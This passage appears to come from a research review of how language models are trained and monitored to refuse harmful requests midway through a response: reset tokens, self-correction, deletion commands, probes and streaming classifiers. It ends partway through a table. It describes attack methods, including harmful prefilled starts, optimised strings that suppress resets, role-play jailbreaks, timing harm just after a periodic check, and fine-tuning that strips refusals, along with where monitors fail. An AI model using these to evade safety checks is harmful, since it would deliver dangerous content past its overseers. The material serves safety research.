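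Decoupled refusal training seems to do both. After ordinary safety training, about 20% of LLaMA3-70B's refusals came after the start of the response. After training with either or both parts of the new loss, 50% to 55% did. When the model was trained to predict "sorry" at every position, 22.3% of responses had a refusal word after the 30th token.

Combining these shares with the average attack success rates gives a rough estimate of how much opening and later refusals each contribute. With ordinary training, 29.4% of responses were safe, with opening refusals making up about 24% of all responses and later refusals 6%. With the full method, 91.2% were safe, with roughly 41% to 46% opening refusals and 46% to 50% later ones. About a third of the improvement therefore came from refusing at the start and two-thirds from refusing later. This split could be quite inaccurate because the calculation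 assumes that every safe response was a refusal and that the same shares apply to all six attacks.

Most of the later refusals still came before any harmful content. The usual scoring rule counted a response as safe if it gave only part of the harmful information, which could have favoured a method that makes the model stop halfway. The researchers therefore rescored the responses under a stricter rule that allowed no harmful steps, and the results hardly changed. A typical late refusal followed an agreeable phrase or harmless text that the attack had asked for. The model had learned to refuse when the harmful part was about to begin, which is more useful to the public than refusing after it has given the instructions.

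With RECAP, the final answer can open with a refusal even when the model changes course late in its reasoning. After an injected flawed start, the first sign of reconsidering came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning for 31.1% of prompts and in the last quarter for 12.0%, so the model hadn't simply learned to object as soon as the injected text ended. On disguised requests with nothing injected, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. One request spelled out a weapon part in unusual characters. Both models decoded it, but only the RECAP model then questioned whether it should help.

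Peng and colleagues also tested RECAP when the model couldn't reconsider in the trace. They supplied the whole trace and closed it, so that the model had to answer immediately. R1-8B still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. The model must therefore have also learned to give a safe answer in spite of the reasoning in the trace.

Recovering from injected reasoning and resisting disguised requests also improved at different rates. When Peng and colleagues injected flawed reasoning on a quarter of the harmful prompts, safe answers after a flawed start rose from 87.5% to 95.2%, but safe answers to disguised requests fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. They write that every proportion they tried improved both, but their table contradicts this. Raising the proportion to three-quarters increased safe answers after a flawed start by less than two points,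 to 96.8%, while safe answers to disguised requests rose to 85.8%. A model can therefore become good at recovering from a harmful start without becoming any harder to fool with a disguised request, so a high score on the first test is weak evidence about the second.

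## Training models to discard or rewrite what they have written

RECAP and the other recovery methods teach a model to correct itself, but any harmful text it has already written stays in the response. Another group of methods trains the model to mark such text for removal, and software then deletes it from what the user receives. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known version in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. They suspected that a model could more easily judge whether a response was safe after writing a few words of it than avoid every bad opening.

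### The reset token

Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When a partial answer becomes unsafe, the model should write this token and then start a new response. The user receives only the text after the token. The abandoned text remains in the model's input, where it may serve as an example of what to avoid.

Training starts with a request $x$, a safe response $r$ and an unsafe response $h$. The fine-tuning loss is

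$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid x)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to reset and respond safely after $k$ tokens of the unsafe response, and the second is ordinary training on the safe response. As in the recovery methods, the loss excludes the unsafe tokens. To choose $k$, the researchers tried random cut-off points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the text before the cut unsafe. An earlier cut might leave the model with nothing unsafe to recognise, and a much later one would waste tokens.

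Preference tuning with DPO then uses two kinds of pair:

| Purpose | Better response | Worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a needed reset | Start of the unsafe response, reset, safe response | The complete unsafe response |
| Punish a needless reset | The safe response | Start of the safe response, reset, unsafe response |

In the first pair, the shared unsafe opening cancels out, as in *Course-Correction*, so the model learns to prefer resetting at that point over carrying on. The second pair discourages needless resets less directly, because its worse response contains one but also ends in unsafe text, and the model can lower the loss just by making that ending less likely. The pairs don't discourage resetting from one safe response to another. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would do this, but left it out for simplicity.

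### Results on ordinary harmful requests

The researchers trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 12,260 general pairs and 1,367 safety pairs, with and without resets. In early trials, an even mix of general and safety data had made the models much less helpful but not meaningfully safer. They tested the models on 1,033 harmful requests.

| Training | Llama: unsafe responses | Llama: resets | Gemma: unsafe responses | Gemma: resets |
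|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

After fine-tuning alone, the models almost never reset, so their safety barely improved. Preference tuning made resets common and cut Llama's unsafe responses by more than two-thirds. (The abstract gives Llama's starting rate of unsafe responses as 6.1%, but the table and the main text give 5.3%.) Llama's score on a general helpfulness test rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned some of its particular standards.

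Many of the resets were unnecessary. In one example, the Llama model refused, reset, and then refused again in different words. The preference pairs do not penalise this behaviour.

An experiment on speed by Zhang and colleagues also gives a rough estimate of how many resets prevented unsafe responses. They subtracted up to 20 from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 20 divides the odds of a reset by about 485 million, which practically switches resets off. Llama's rate of unsafe responses then only doubled, to about 3%. With resets on, the model had reset on about 515 of the 1,033 requests, so only around 15 of those resets prevented an unsafe response. The matching model without resets had a rate of 5.2%, so more than half of the improvement remained when the model could hardly reset. Training on the reset examples seems to have made the model safer in other ways, perhaps by making it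 less likely to begin an unsafe answer.

Needless resets also slow responses. On the harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first token that the model kept, and the system delivered 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Subtracting 5 from the logit removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On general requests, the models hardly ever reset, so throughput barely changed.

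Resets helped more when the model sampled its words at random instead of always taking the most probable one. At a temperature of 1, the Llama model's unsafe rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. Random sampling sometimes picks a bad opening that the model would normally avoid, and a reset lets the model start again. Someone who tried each request ten times would still have got at least one unsafe response to 16% of the requests with resets, and to 66% without them.

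### Results under attack

The next table shows attack success rates for the Llama models after preference tuning. The attacker knows how resets work but can't write the reset token or change its probability directly.

| Attack | Without resets | With resets | Responses containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful start | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised string | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Optimised string that also discourages resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
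| Role-play prompts refined by automatic search | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

Resets worked best against harmful starts, the condition closest to the training examples. The attack string that discouraged resets halved how often the model reset, but it succeeded only slightly more often than the ordinary attack string, even with about four times the usual compute. To suppress a reset, the attacker has to keep its probability low at every token of a long answer.

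The role-play result reveals a different weakness. Only 15.5% of those responses had no reset, but 37.0% were harmful, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and then gave a harmful answer anyway. The role-play prompt was still in the input and could influence the second attempt as much as the first. Zhang and colleagues say responses after a reset are almost always safe, but that was evidently not true under this attack. They also note that a provider could discard the second attempt and send a standard refusal, which on these figures would have limited harmful responses to at most 15.5%.

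### Removing only the offending passage

A full reset can discard several pages of good code because of one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage. The model writes a marker, repeats the passage word for word, writes a second marker and gives a replacement, then continues the answer. Each safety policy has its own markers, so a provider can make corrections under one policy more or less frequent. For example, a medical researcher could turn off the policy against medical advice.

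In the main test of BSAFE, the model had to continue 100 responses that each began helpfully and then turned toxic. With Gemma 2 9B, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary chat model, 45% against a reset method and 9% against BSAFE. But the paper attributes the reset method in this comparison to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples delete nothing, so the 45% may be weak evidence about the reset token. The test examples also had much the same form as BSAFE's training data, which favours BSAFE.

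The training data had a drawback that the first tests missed. A larger Gemma model had written all 128,000 question-and-answer pairs, including the harmful passages and corrections. Scores on two mathematics tests barely changed after training, but these tests didn't measure the quality of ordinary answers. When some of the same researchers later compared a BSAFE-trained model with a standard chat model on real users' requests, a judge model rated the BSAFE answers better only 28.2% of the time.

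That later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), replaces the repeated passage with a shorter command. The model names the type of violation, states how many tokens to delete, and carries on writing. Software removes that many tokens from the output, but they stay in the model's input. Each correction used an average of 73 fewer tokens than with BSAFE.

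The new training data, called BSAFE+, starts from the model's own good answers. The researchers insert a harmful passage at a plausible point in each answer, so they know how many tokens the model should delete and how the answer should continue. The judge preferred the answers of the model trained on this data 49.4% of the time, practically a tie.

### Learning when to delete

The 2026 method then adds reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, and a second model, the critic, checks them for violations and gives each response one of these scores:

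| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in the response | −1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a passage that was harmless | −0.5 |

Unlike the reset token's preference pairs, these scores penalize every needless deletion. Suppose a passage has probability $p$ of being a violation, the rest of the response is safe, and the model can always continue well. Deleting the passage scores $p - 0.5(1-p)$ on average, and leaving it scores $(1-p) - p$. The two are equal at $p = 3/7$, so deletion has the higher average score once the chance of a violation exceeds about 43%.

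Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range of attack success rates across them.

| Training | Harmful text inserted mid-response | Ordinary harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| BSAFE+ data only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| BSAFE+ data, then reinforcement learning with deletion | 3–7% | 1–2% |

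Fine-tuning on the BSAFE+ data was enough to handle inserted text, which closely resembles that data. The reinforcement stage helped on ordinary requests, where the model had to catch its own violations. That stage doesn't seem to need an excellent critic, since training with one that was right 82% of the time on a small validation set still brought the rate down to 2–4%.

The paper also reports large improvements against optimised strings and altered sampling settings, but the baselines for these attacks are doubtful. The standard model's four attack success rates are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which isn't among the models trained here. The trained model's rates are low, between 1.0% and 4.7%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

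When the researchers blocked the deletion commands, the success rate of ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%. It rose to 7% when they blocked the commands only in the middle of a response. This model evidently still began many harmful answers and relied on deleting them, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Llama model stayed fairly safe with its resets switched off. The scoring may be partly responsible, because a violation that the model deletes and replaces well earns the same +1 as a response that was safe throughout. Such a violation does no harm if the user never sees the deleted text.

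Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed after this training, but those tests do not measure over-refusal or how often the model deletes harmless passages from ordinary answers.

### Resets compared with RECAP

RECAP rewards a reasoning model for recovering from flawed reasoning, without using a special token or deleting any text. Peng and colleagues compared it with reset training on R1-8B. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests.

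| Test | Fine-tuning | Reset training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 73.5% | 84.4% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, flawed start | 57.5% | 67.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 71.6% | 74.0% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Attacks written by experts | 74.3% | 78.5% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| Helpful answers, XSTest | 80.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

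Reset training did worse than the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline on openly harmful requests, with or without a flawed start, and on XSTest. It also scored lower on two of three mathematics tests. It did better on expert attacks and slightly better on disguised requests.

Reset training used fine-tuning and DPO while RECAP used reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't show cleanly whether it is better to delete harmful text or correct it. Plain fine-tuning is a closer comparison, and reset training beat it on all four safety tests, though with more over-refusal. Reset training's low score after a flawed start is still surprising, because resets handled harmful starts well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Those starts were short, agreeable phrases, whereas Peng and colleagues injected 200 words of reasoning, which may be harder to recognise as unsafe. A reset also leaves that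 reasoning in the model's input.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RECAP than its name suggests. It also uses reinforcement learning to teach recovery within the reasoning trace, but the flawed starts come from the model being trained. A monitoring model finds the point where a trace turns unsafe, and training restarts from there. On Qwen3-8B, safe answers to disguised requests rose to 95.1%, compared with 80.2% for RECAP and 82.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On R1-8B, the lead over RECAP was less than two points. A model may learn more from its own mistakes than from another model's, especially if, like Qwen3, it reasons differently from the model that produced RECAP's flawed traces.

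### When the reader has already seen the text

Most chat services stream their responses, showing each token soon after the model writes it, so a deletion command can arrive after the reader has seen the text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) describes the same dilemma for software that checks complete responses. The service can either show text immediately and risk users seeing harmful content before it is withdrawn, or make all users wait until the response has been checked.

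A full reset is particularly awkward because it can remove everything back to the first word. Zhang and colleagues' system deletes text only once generation is complete. The extra second they measured is the wait for the first token that survives, but any token could still be discarded until the response ends. A service that must never show discarded text would therefore keep the user waiting ten seconds for the first word of a 500-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second. Allowing resets only near the start would shorten the wait but lose protection against later harm.

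Deleting a limited passage is easier to hide. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a small buffer of recent tokens. At the same speed, a 100-token buffer would delay the first word by two seconds, and the text would then appear at the normal rate. Since their method saves tokens mainly by not repeating the deleted passage, the average passage was probably a little under 80 tokens long. This buffer would hide many deletions, but a passage that was longer, or that the model deleted late, would already be partly on the screen.

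Commercial services face this problem when a separate classifier interrupts a response. In 2023 Microsoft offered some approved customers a faster mode in which filters ran alongside the stream, and warned that users might see some harmful content before the filters acted. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, streams from Claude 4 and later models can end partway with the stop reason "refusal". In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic told developers that it added no refusal message and that they had to remove or update the refused turn before continuing the conversation. Removing the turn keeps the text out of the model's later input, but developers still have to decide what to do about the text already on the user's screen.

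Some models can also erase text from their own input. Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, so software can mask a position again and have the model rewrite it. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this when a classifier flags the first block of text as unsafe. The harmful words then no longer influence what follows, though this doesn't help a reader who has already seen them.

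*SafeRI* (2026) avoids deletion by training models that accept both images and text to stop just before the first clearly risky token, with a visible phrase such as "I should stop here". The check at each token can affect only later tokens, so the method depends on detecting the danger in time.

A visible correction of this kind resembles human self-repair, in which the listener hears both the mistake and the correction. With a hidden deletion, both versions remain in the model's input, but the reader sees only the corrected one, unless the deleted text had already appeared on the screen. Self-repair works because the listener wants the corrected word, whereas someone who asked for dangerous instructions wants the deleted text and may have copied it before it disappeared.

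## Tests at greater depths and checks made during generation

Most of the harmful starts described so far were no more than 100 tokens long, but a detailed answer can run to thousands. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a paper from October 2025, tested models much further into a response. Its remedy checks the text at intervals as the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

### Harmful starts of up to 2,500 tokens

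To get long harmful answers, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard test sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the first part of each answer, from a few dozen tokens up to 2,500, and searched the next 50 tokens those models generated for a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

On AdvBench, one of the sets, ordinary aligned models refused almost every request when they wrote their own openings. After 25 harmful tokens, they refused less than 10% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

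The paper also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, and 47% to 61% of the time after 500, depending on the test set. The version without recovery training refused 0% to 1.3% of the time after 500 harmful tokens.

The recovery examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens. If the model had learned to refuse only within that range, it would have done as badly as the untrained version at 500 tokens. It did better, so part of what it learned carried over to depths it had never seen, though much of the protection was lost. The paper concludes that this kind of training leads to an arms race, in which an attacker only has to supply a longer start. That seems fair for examples that stop at 100 tokens, but it may not apply to decoupled refusal training or to Xu and colleagues' pairs, which reach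 much further into a harmful answer and were not tested in the paper.

A deeper start also contains more harmful text, so these results can't separate the effects of depth and length. Length also mattered in Lyu and colleagues' tests. Phrase matching makes its usual errors, and here it also misses any refusal after the 50th token. These errors are unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to below 10%, but they could shift the figures for the recovery-trained Gemma by several points. All the harmful text came from one GPT model, and a model might be more or less willing to continue an answer in its own style.

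### A second opening in the middle of a response

Safety training gives a model a lot of practice at refusing right after the tokens that mark the start of its turn. The researchers found that inserting these tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as if it were starting a new reply. The method therefore exploits shallow safety alignment by creating another start of turn, for example at token 500, rather than teaching the model to refuse at that depth.

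In the simpler version, software copies the response at regular checkpoints, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the turn marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If this trial continuation contains a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the response ends. Otherwise, the software discards the trial and the original response continues. This method needs no training, but at that interval the model writes up to 20% more text.

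The other version replaces the trial with a linear probe that reads the inserted marker and classifies the response as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained it on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful responses, sampling each one every 25 tokens up to a depth of 500, for a total of 600,000 samples. Its accuracy on held-out samples was above 99.5% across several model families. Probes that read the last ordinary token of the response did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1, inserting a line break also worked less well than inserting part of the turn marker.

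False alarms add up over a long answer. If each of 20 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, they would wrongly stop nearly one harmless answer in ten. The measured rates were much lower, so false alarms must be rarer than 0.5% per check or tend to fall on the same few responses.

The paper presents the probe as reading the model's own "innate" judgement of safety, but the results for a distilled DeepSeek model suggest a more limited interpretation. Trial continuations worked poorly on this model, yet the probe still flagged nearly all the harmful starts. The model's internal activity evidently contained information about harm that didn't lead it to refuse but that a probe trained on 10,000 harmful responses could use.

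A more serious problem is that the harmful training responses and the harmful starts in the test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, according to the paper's appendix. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm. Tests in which the attacked model writes its own answer are fairer.

### How the checks compare

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian are separate classifiers. The first column of figures averages the four test sets, and the second averages four attacks that alter the request, each tried on 50 AdvBench prompts.

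| Method | Refused or flagged after 500 harmful tokens | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 55.6% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its text is harmful | 97.0% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93.4% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 98.0% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Turn marker, trial continuation | 87.2% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
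| Turn marker, probe | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

The probe also did well against the attacks. Gemma wrote its own answers in those tests, so the probe can't have relied only on the GPT model's style. Granite Guardian and self-judgement stopped slightly more attacks, but with 50 prompts per attack, a single prompt changes the result by two percentage points, and the differences are too small to rank the three methods. The probe's clearer advantage is its low rate of false alarms.

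For the first two methods, the last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model itself refused, but for the others it seems to give only the share that the check flagged. Gemma refuses 14.0% of these prompts without any check, so users would still get those refusals with the probe running.

Asking the model to judge its own text stopped most harmful responses but also flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts. It also worked badly with reasoning models, which need to write a lot before they reach a useful verdict. Trial continuations gave fewer false alarms on Gemma but depended heavily on how well the model was already aligned. With them, the same attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 and 60.0% of the time on Ministral-8B. They also returned Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to 90% or more at every depth, although the researchers had no access to its internal activity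 and could only add an extra turn containing the word "assistant".

In the attack tests, software ran a check every 25 tokens, and an attack failed if any check raised a flag. A flag near the end of a harmful answer therefore counted as a complete defence. The scoring could also understate the defence, because a harmless reply that rightly got no flag counted as a successful attack.

### Checks after further fine-tuning

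Companies often fine-tune models, which can weaken their safety training. The recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The probe still caught more than 99% of these cases after 1,000 steps. When the researchers fine-tuned on harmful answers instead, the probe caught about 90% of cases on Gemma and nearly all on Llama 2.

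The probe held up much less well against attacks that alter the request. Before fine-tuning, role-play prompts refined by automatic search succeeded on 2% of requests to Gemma with the probe running. After 500 steps of harmless fine-tuning they succeeded on 50%, and after 1,000 steps on 44%. The fine-tuning was stored as a removable set of extra weights, and switching these off during each check lowered the success rates only to 38% and 34%. Surprisingly, harmful fine-tuning raised the success rate less, to 20% and 12% at the same two points.

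According to the paper's abstract, the method is resilient to both kinds of fine-tuning. This holds for harmful starts but not for these attacks on Gemma. Some of the 50% may be harmless replies that needed no flag. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model would be unwise to assume the old probe works as well on the new version.

### Classifiers that read text as it streams

*Any-Depth Alignment* argues that separate classifiers are too slow to stop a response in progress. An 8-billion-parameter classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token response, while the probe took about 25 milliseconds at any length because it reused the model's computation. But the argument assumes the classifier rereads the whole response at every check. Streaming classifiers keep their earlier computation and process only each new token.

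Running an ordinary classifier on unfinished text can cause many false alarms. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses and then applied it after each token. It wrongly stopped 37% of harmless responses. A version trained with labels for individual tokens wrongly stopped about 2% and caught 97% of the harmful ones, on average after 18% of the response. A service can also require several flagged tokens before it stops a response. As the required number rose, the share of stopped responses that were harmful went from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from 99% to 91%.

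Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, got more encouraging results from classifiers trained only on complete responses. Given the first 30% of a response, five such classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response score on a measure that combines precision and recall. The two findings are compatible because Mishra and colleagues scored one check at a fixed point, while Li and colleagues' classifier could make a mistake at every token. Mishra and colleagues didn't run a complete system that stops responses, so their figures don't show how many harmless responses such a system would interrupt.

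They do give a good reason to wait for some of the response before blocking anything. About 53% of their 6,000 prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% led any of seven models to write a harmful response, and only 18 did so for all seven. A filter that blocked every prompt with a malicious label would mostly have blocked safe replies.

A streaming classifier also needs a rule for when harm begins. The training method in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) cuts a harmful response after each token and has several models continue from there. A token marks the start of harm if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe and a judge model agrees that the text so far is already unsafe. The judge is meant to exclude harmless phrases that the models mostly continue in harmful ways. In use, the classifier must flag two tokens in a row before the response counts as unsafe. It scored about two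 points lower than a version that reads complete responses. Its first flag fell in the first harmful sentence in about 86% of 813 responses where people had marked that sentence.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a response are, so it can stop the response before anything harmful appears. At 8 billion parameters, the classifier scored 81.9 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 80.4 for the matching Qwen3Guard model. The improvement is small, and a classifier that acts on a forecast will sometimes stop a response that would have stayed safe. *FreoStream* (2026) argues that, because streaming classifiers lack the later text, they block too much sensitive but harmless content and become less reliable under attack.

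### Classifiers that judge the request instead

A classifier that is reacting to the request can appear to detect harm early in the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The paper's first classifier flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

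The cause resembled one proposed for shallow safety alignment. In 97.8% of the harmful training responses, the harm began at the first token, so training did little to teach the classifier to detect a later shift from safe to harmful. Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 responses in matched safe and harmful versions, with about half of the harmful ones opening safely. They trained a copy of the classifier on these and averaged its weights with the original's. The averaged classifier made 38% fewer false alarms across six benchmarks, and average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

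Averaging made the classifier worse at catching harm that starts late in a response. In an earlier round of training, the averaged classifier had a recall of 47.6% on the mid-response test, while the copy trained only on matched responses had 72.6%. The copy did worse on the ordinary benchmarks, with an F1 of 76.3 compared with 81.0 for the averaged classifier. A developer who chose by benchmark score would therefore pick the averaged classifier, even though it misses late harm more often.

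Li and colleagues' results may include some of the same effect. In their data, harmful requests produced 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful responses, while harmless requests produced 10,154 of the 16,245 harmless ones. A classifier based only on whether the request was harmful would have been right about 79% of the time. Their classifier was far more accurate, so it must also have used the response. But about half of the harmful responses were stopped within their first tenth, and some of those early flags could have been based on the request.

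### A probe in a commercial service

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons combine a probe with a separate streaming classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads Claude's internal activity at every token. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

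Their training labels cover a complete exchange and don't say where the harm begins. Ordinary training would therefore penalise the probe for calling a harmless introduction harmless if the response later turned harmful. To avoid this, they weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\bar z_j / \tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, higher meaning more harmful, and $\tau$ is a constant, here 1. Suppose a response has just two scored positions, a harmless introduction with a score of −4 and a harmful instruction with a score of 3. The introduction gets 0.1% of the weight and the instruction 99.9%, so the low score on the introduction costs almost nothing. If the whole response were harmless, the mistaken 3 would get the same 99.9% and a large penalty. This suits streaming because a single false alarm is enough to stop a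 response.

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system cost about one-fortieth as much to run as an earlier version that used one large classifier on everything. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system and found one serious weakness. No single method got answers to all eight test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

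Anthropic's probe reads ordinary tokens without inserting a turn marker. When set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, it let through roughly 1.4% of a fixed set of about 7,000 earlier attack attempts. *Any-Depth Alignment* found ordinary tokens much less informative than inserted markers, but its probe read one layer of the model at a single token, while Anthropic's reads all layers and averages over many tokens. Inserting a marker may therefore not be the only good way to get a clear signal. Neither paper compares the two methods directly, and Anthropic's system covers a much narrower range of harm.

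### What reaches the user before the cut

When a check stops a response, the user may see a sentence break off, perhaps followed by a refusal. Lenin and colleagues list two alternatives to ending the text. The service can replace the rest with a safe answer, or let the response finish and send it for review. Later review doesn't prevent the user from seeing the harmful part. If the check stops a legitimate answer by mistake, the user loses the rest of it and may not be told why.

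When a service checks a response at intervals, the user sees some text before it is checked unless the service holds it back. If harm begins at a random point between two checks and the next check catches it, an average of about 12 harmful tokens reach the user with checks every 25 tokens, and about 50 with checks every 100. A buffer as long as the interval would keep those tokens from the user but add a short delay. An attacker who knows the schedule could also place the harmful part just after a check, as Mishra and colleagues point out for their own checkpoints.

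*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's earlier system, measured how often a stop came too late. The researchers cut each blocked response at the token that triggered the block and had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was already harmful. They found 117 such cases, or 1.17% of all attack attempts. Those attempts include some that a separate check blocked before the model wrote anything, so late stops must make up a larger share of the responses that were cut off.

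*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats harmful starts separately from attacks made through the request, because a harmful start requires control over the opening of the model's turn. Its training method was designed for request attacks, but it also held the success rate of 5- to 25-token harmful starts to 5.5% or less in three of the five models tested. Results for the other two varied, and the paper suggests that some models may still need training on harmful starts.

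The defender also needs control over generation. A company that runs its own model can insert turn markers, read internal activity and stop the output. A developer who uses someone else's model through an online service usually can't see its internal activity and would have to rely on trial continuations or a separate classifier. Someone who downloads an open model can switch off the checks and begin the response with any harmful text they like.

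## Keeping the opening tokens stable

Recovery training and checks during generation both aim to make a response safe at any depth. Another approach is to accept that the first few tokens mostly determine whether a chat model refuses or helps, and try to keep those tokens stable. Further training, attacks and random sampling can all change them.

### How six training steps undo a refusal

Many providers let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data. To measure how this changes the model's predictions at each token position, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of the model's responses to the test requests were harmful. The share rose to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. By then the model had seen each example only three or four times. Fine-tuning changed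 the model's predictions most on the first few tokens, where the gradients were also largest.

Harmless data had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, raised the rate of harmful responses to 22.1% after ten steps and to only 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because Llama 2 usually opens a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples go straight to the summary. The mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, which may disrupt the refusal openings at the same positions. This hypothesis fits how early in fine-tuning the damage occurred.

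The wording of the original safety examples may matter too. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that using the same refusal for every prompt produced much larger gradients than using natural responses to each prompt. An arbitrary fixed string produced gradients about as large as the fixed refusal. The paper links this to how models learn and forget safe behaviour, though these measurements don't separate the effects of wording and length.

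### Penalising change in the first five tokens

If the damage starts in the opening, a provider could let fine-tuning change everything else. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss for each response with

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}\right)$$

This loss resembles the DPO loss, but it works token by token and has no rejected response. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the loss limits change at position $t$. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

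The two extremes show what $\beta_t$ does. As it approaches 0, the term for that token becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus a constant. As it grows very large, the term approaches

$$2 \max\big(\log P_{\text{aligned}} - \log P_\theta,\; 0\big)$$

which is zero once the token is at least as probable as it was in the aligned model. Training then gains nothing by making a cooperative opening more likely.

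Between these extremes, the new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its original one. Suppose training has raised a token from 0.001 to 0.01, so that $\rho_t$ is 10. The multiplier is 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, and 0.89 if it is 0.1. Training has almost stopped pushing the token up in the first case and continues at nearly full strength in the second.

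In the main comparison, only the constrained runs used a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table separates the effects of the constraint and the warm-up for Llama 2, showing the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
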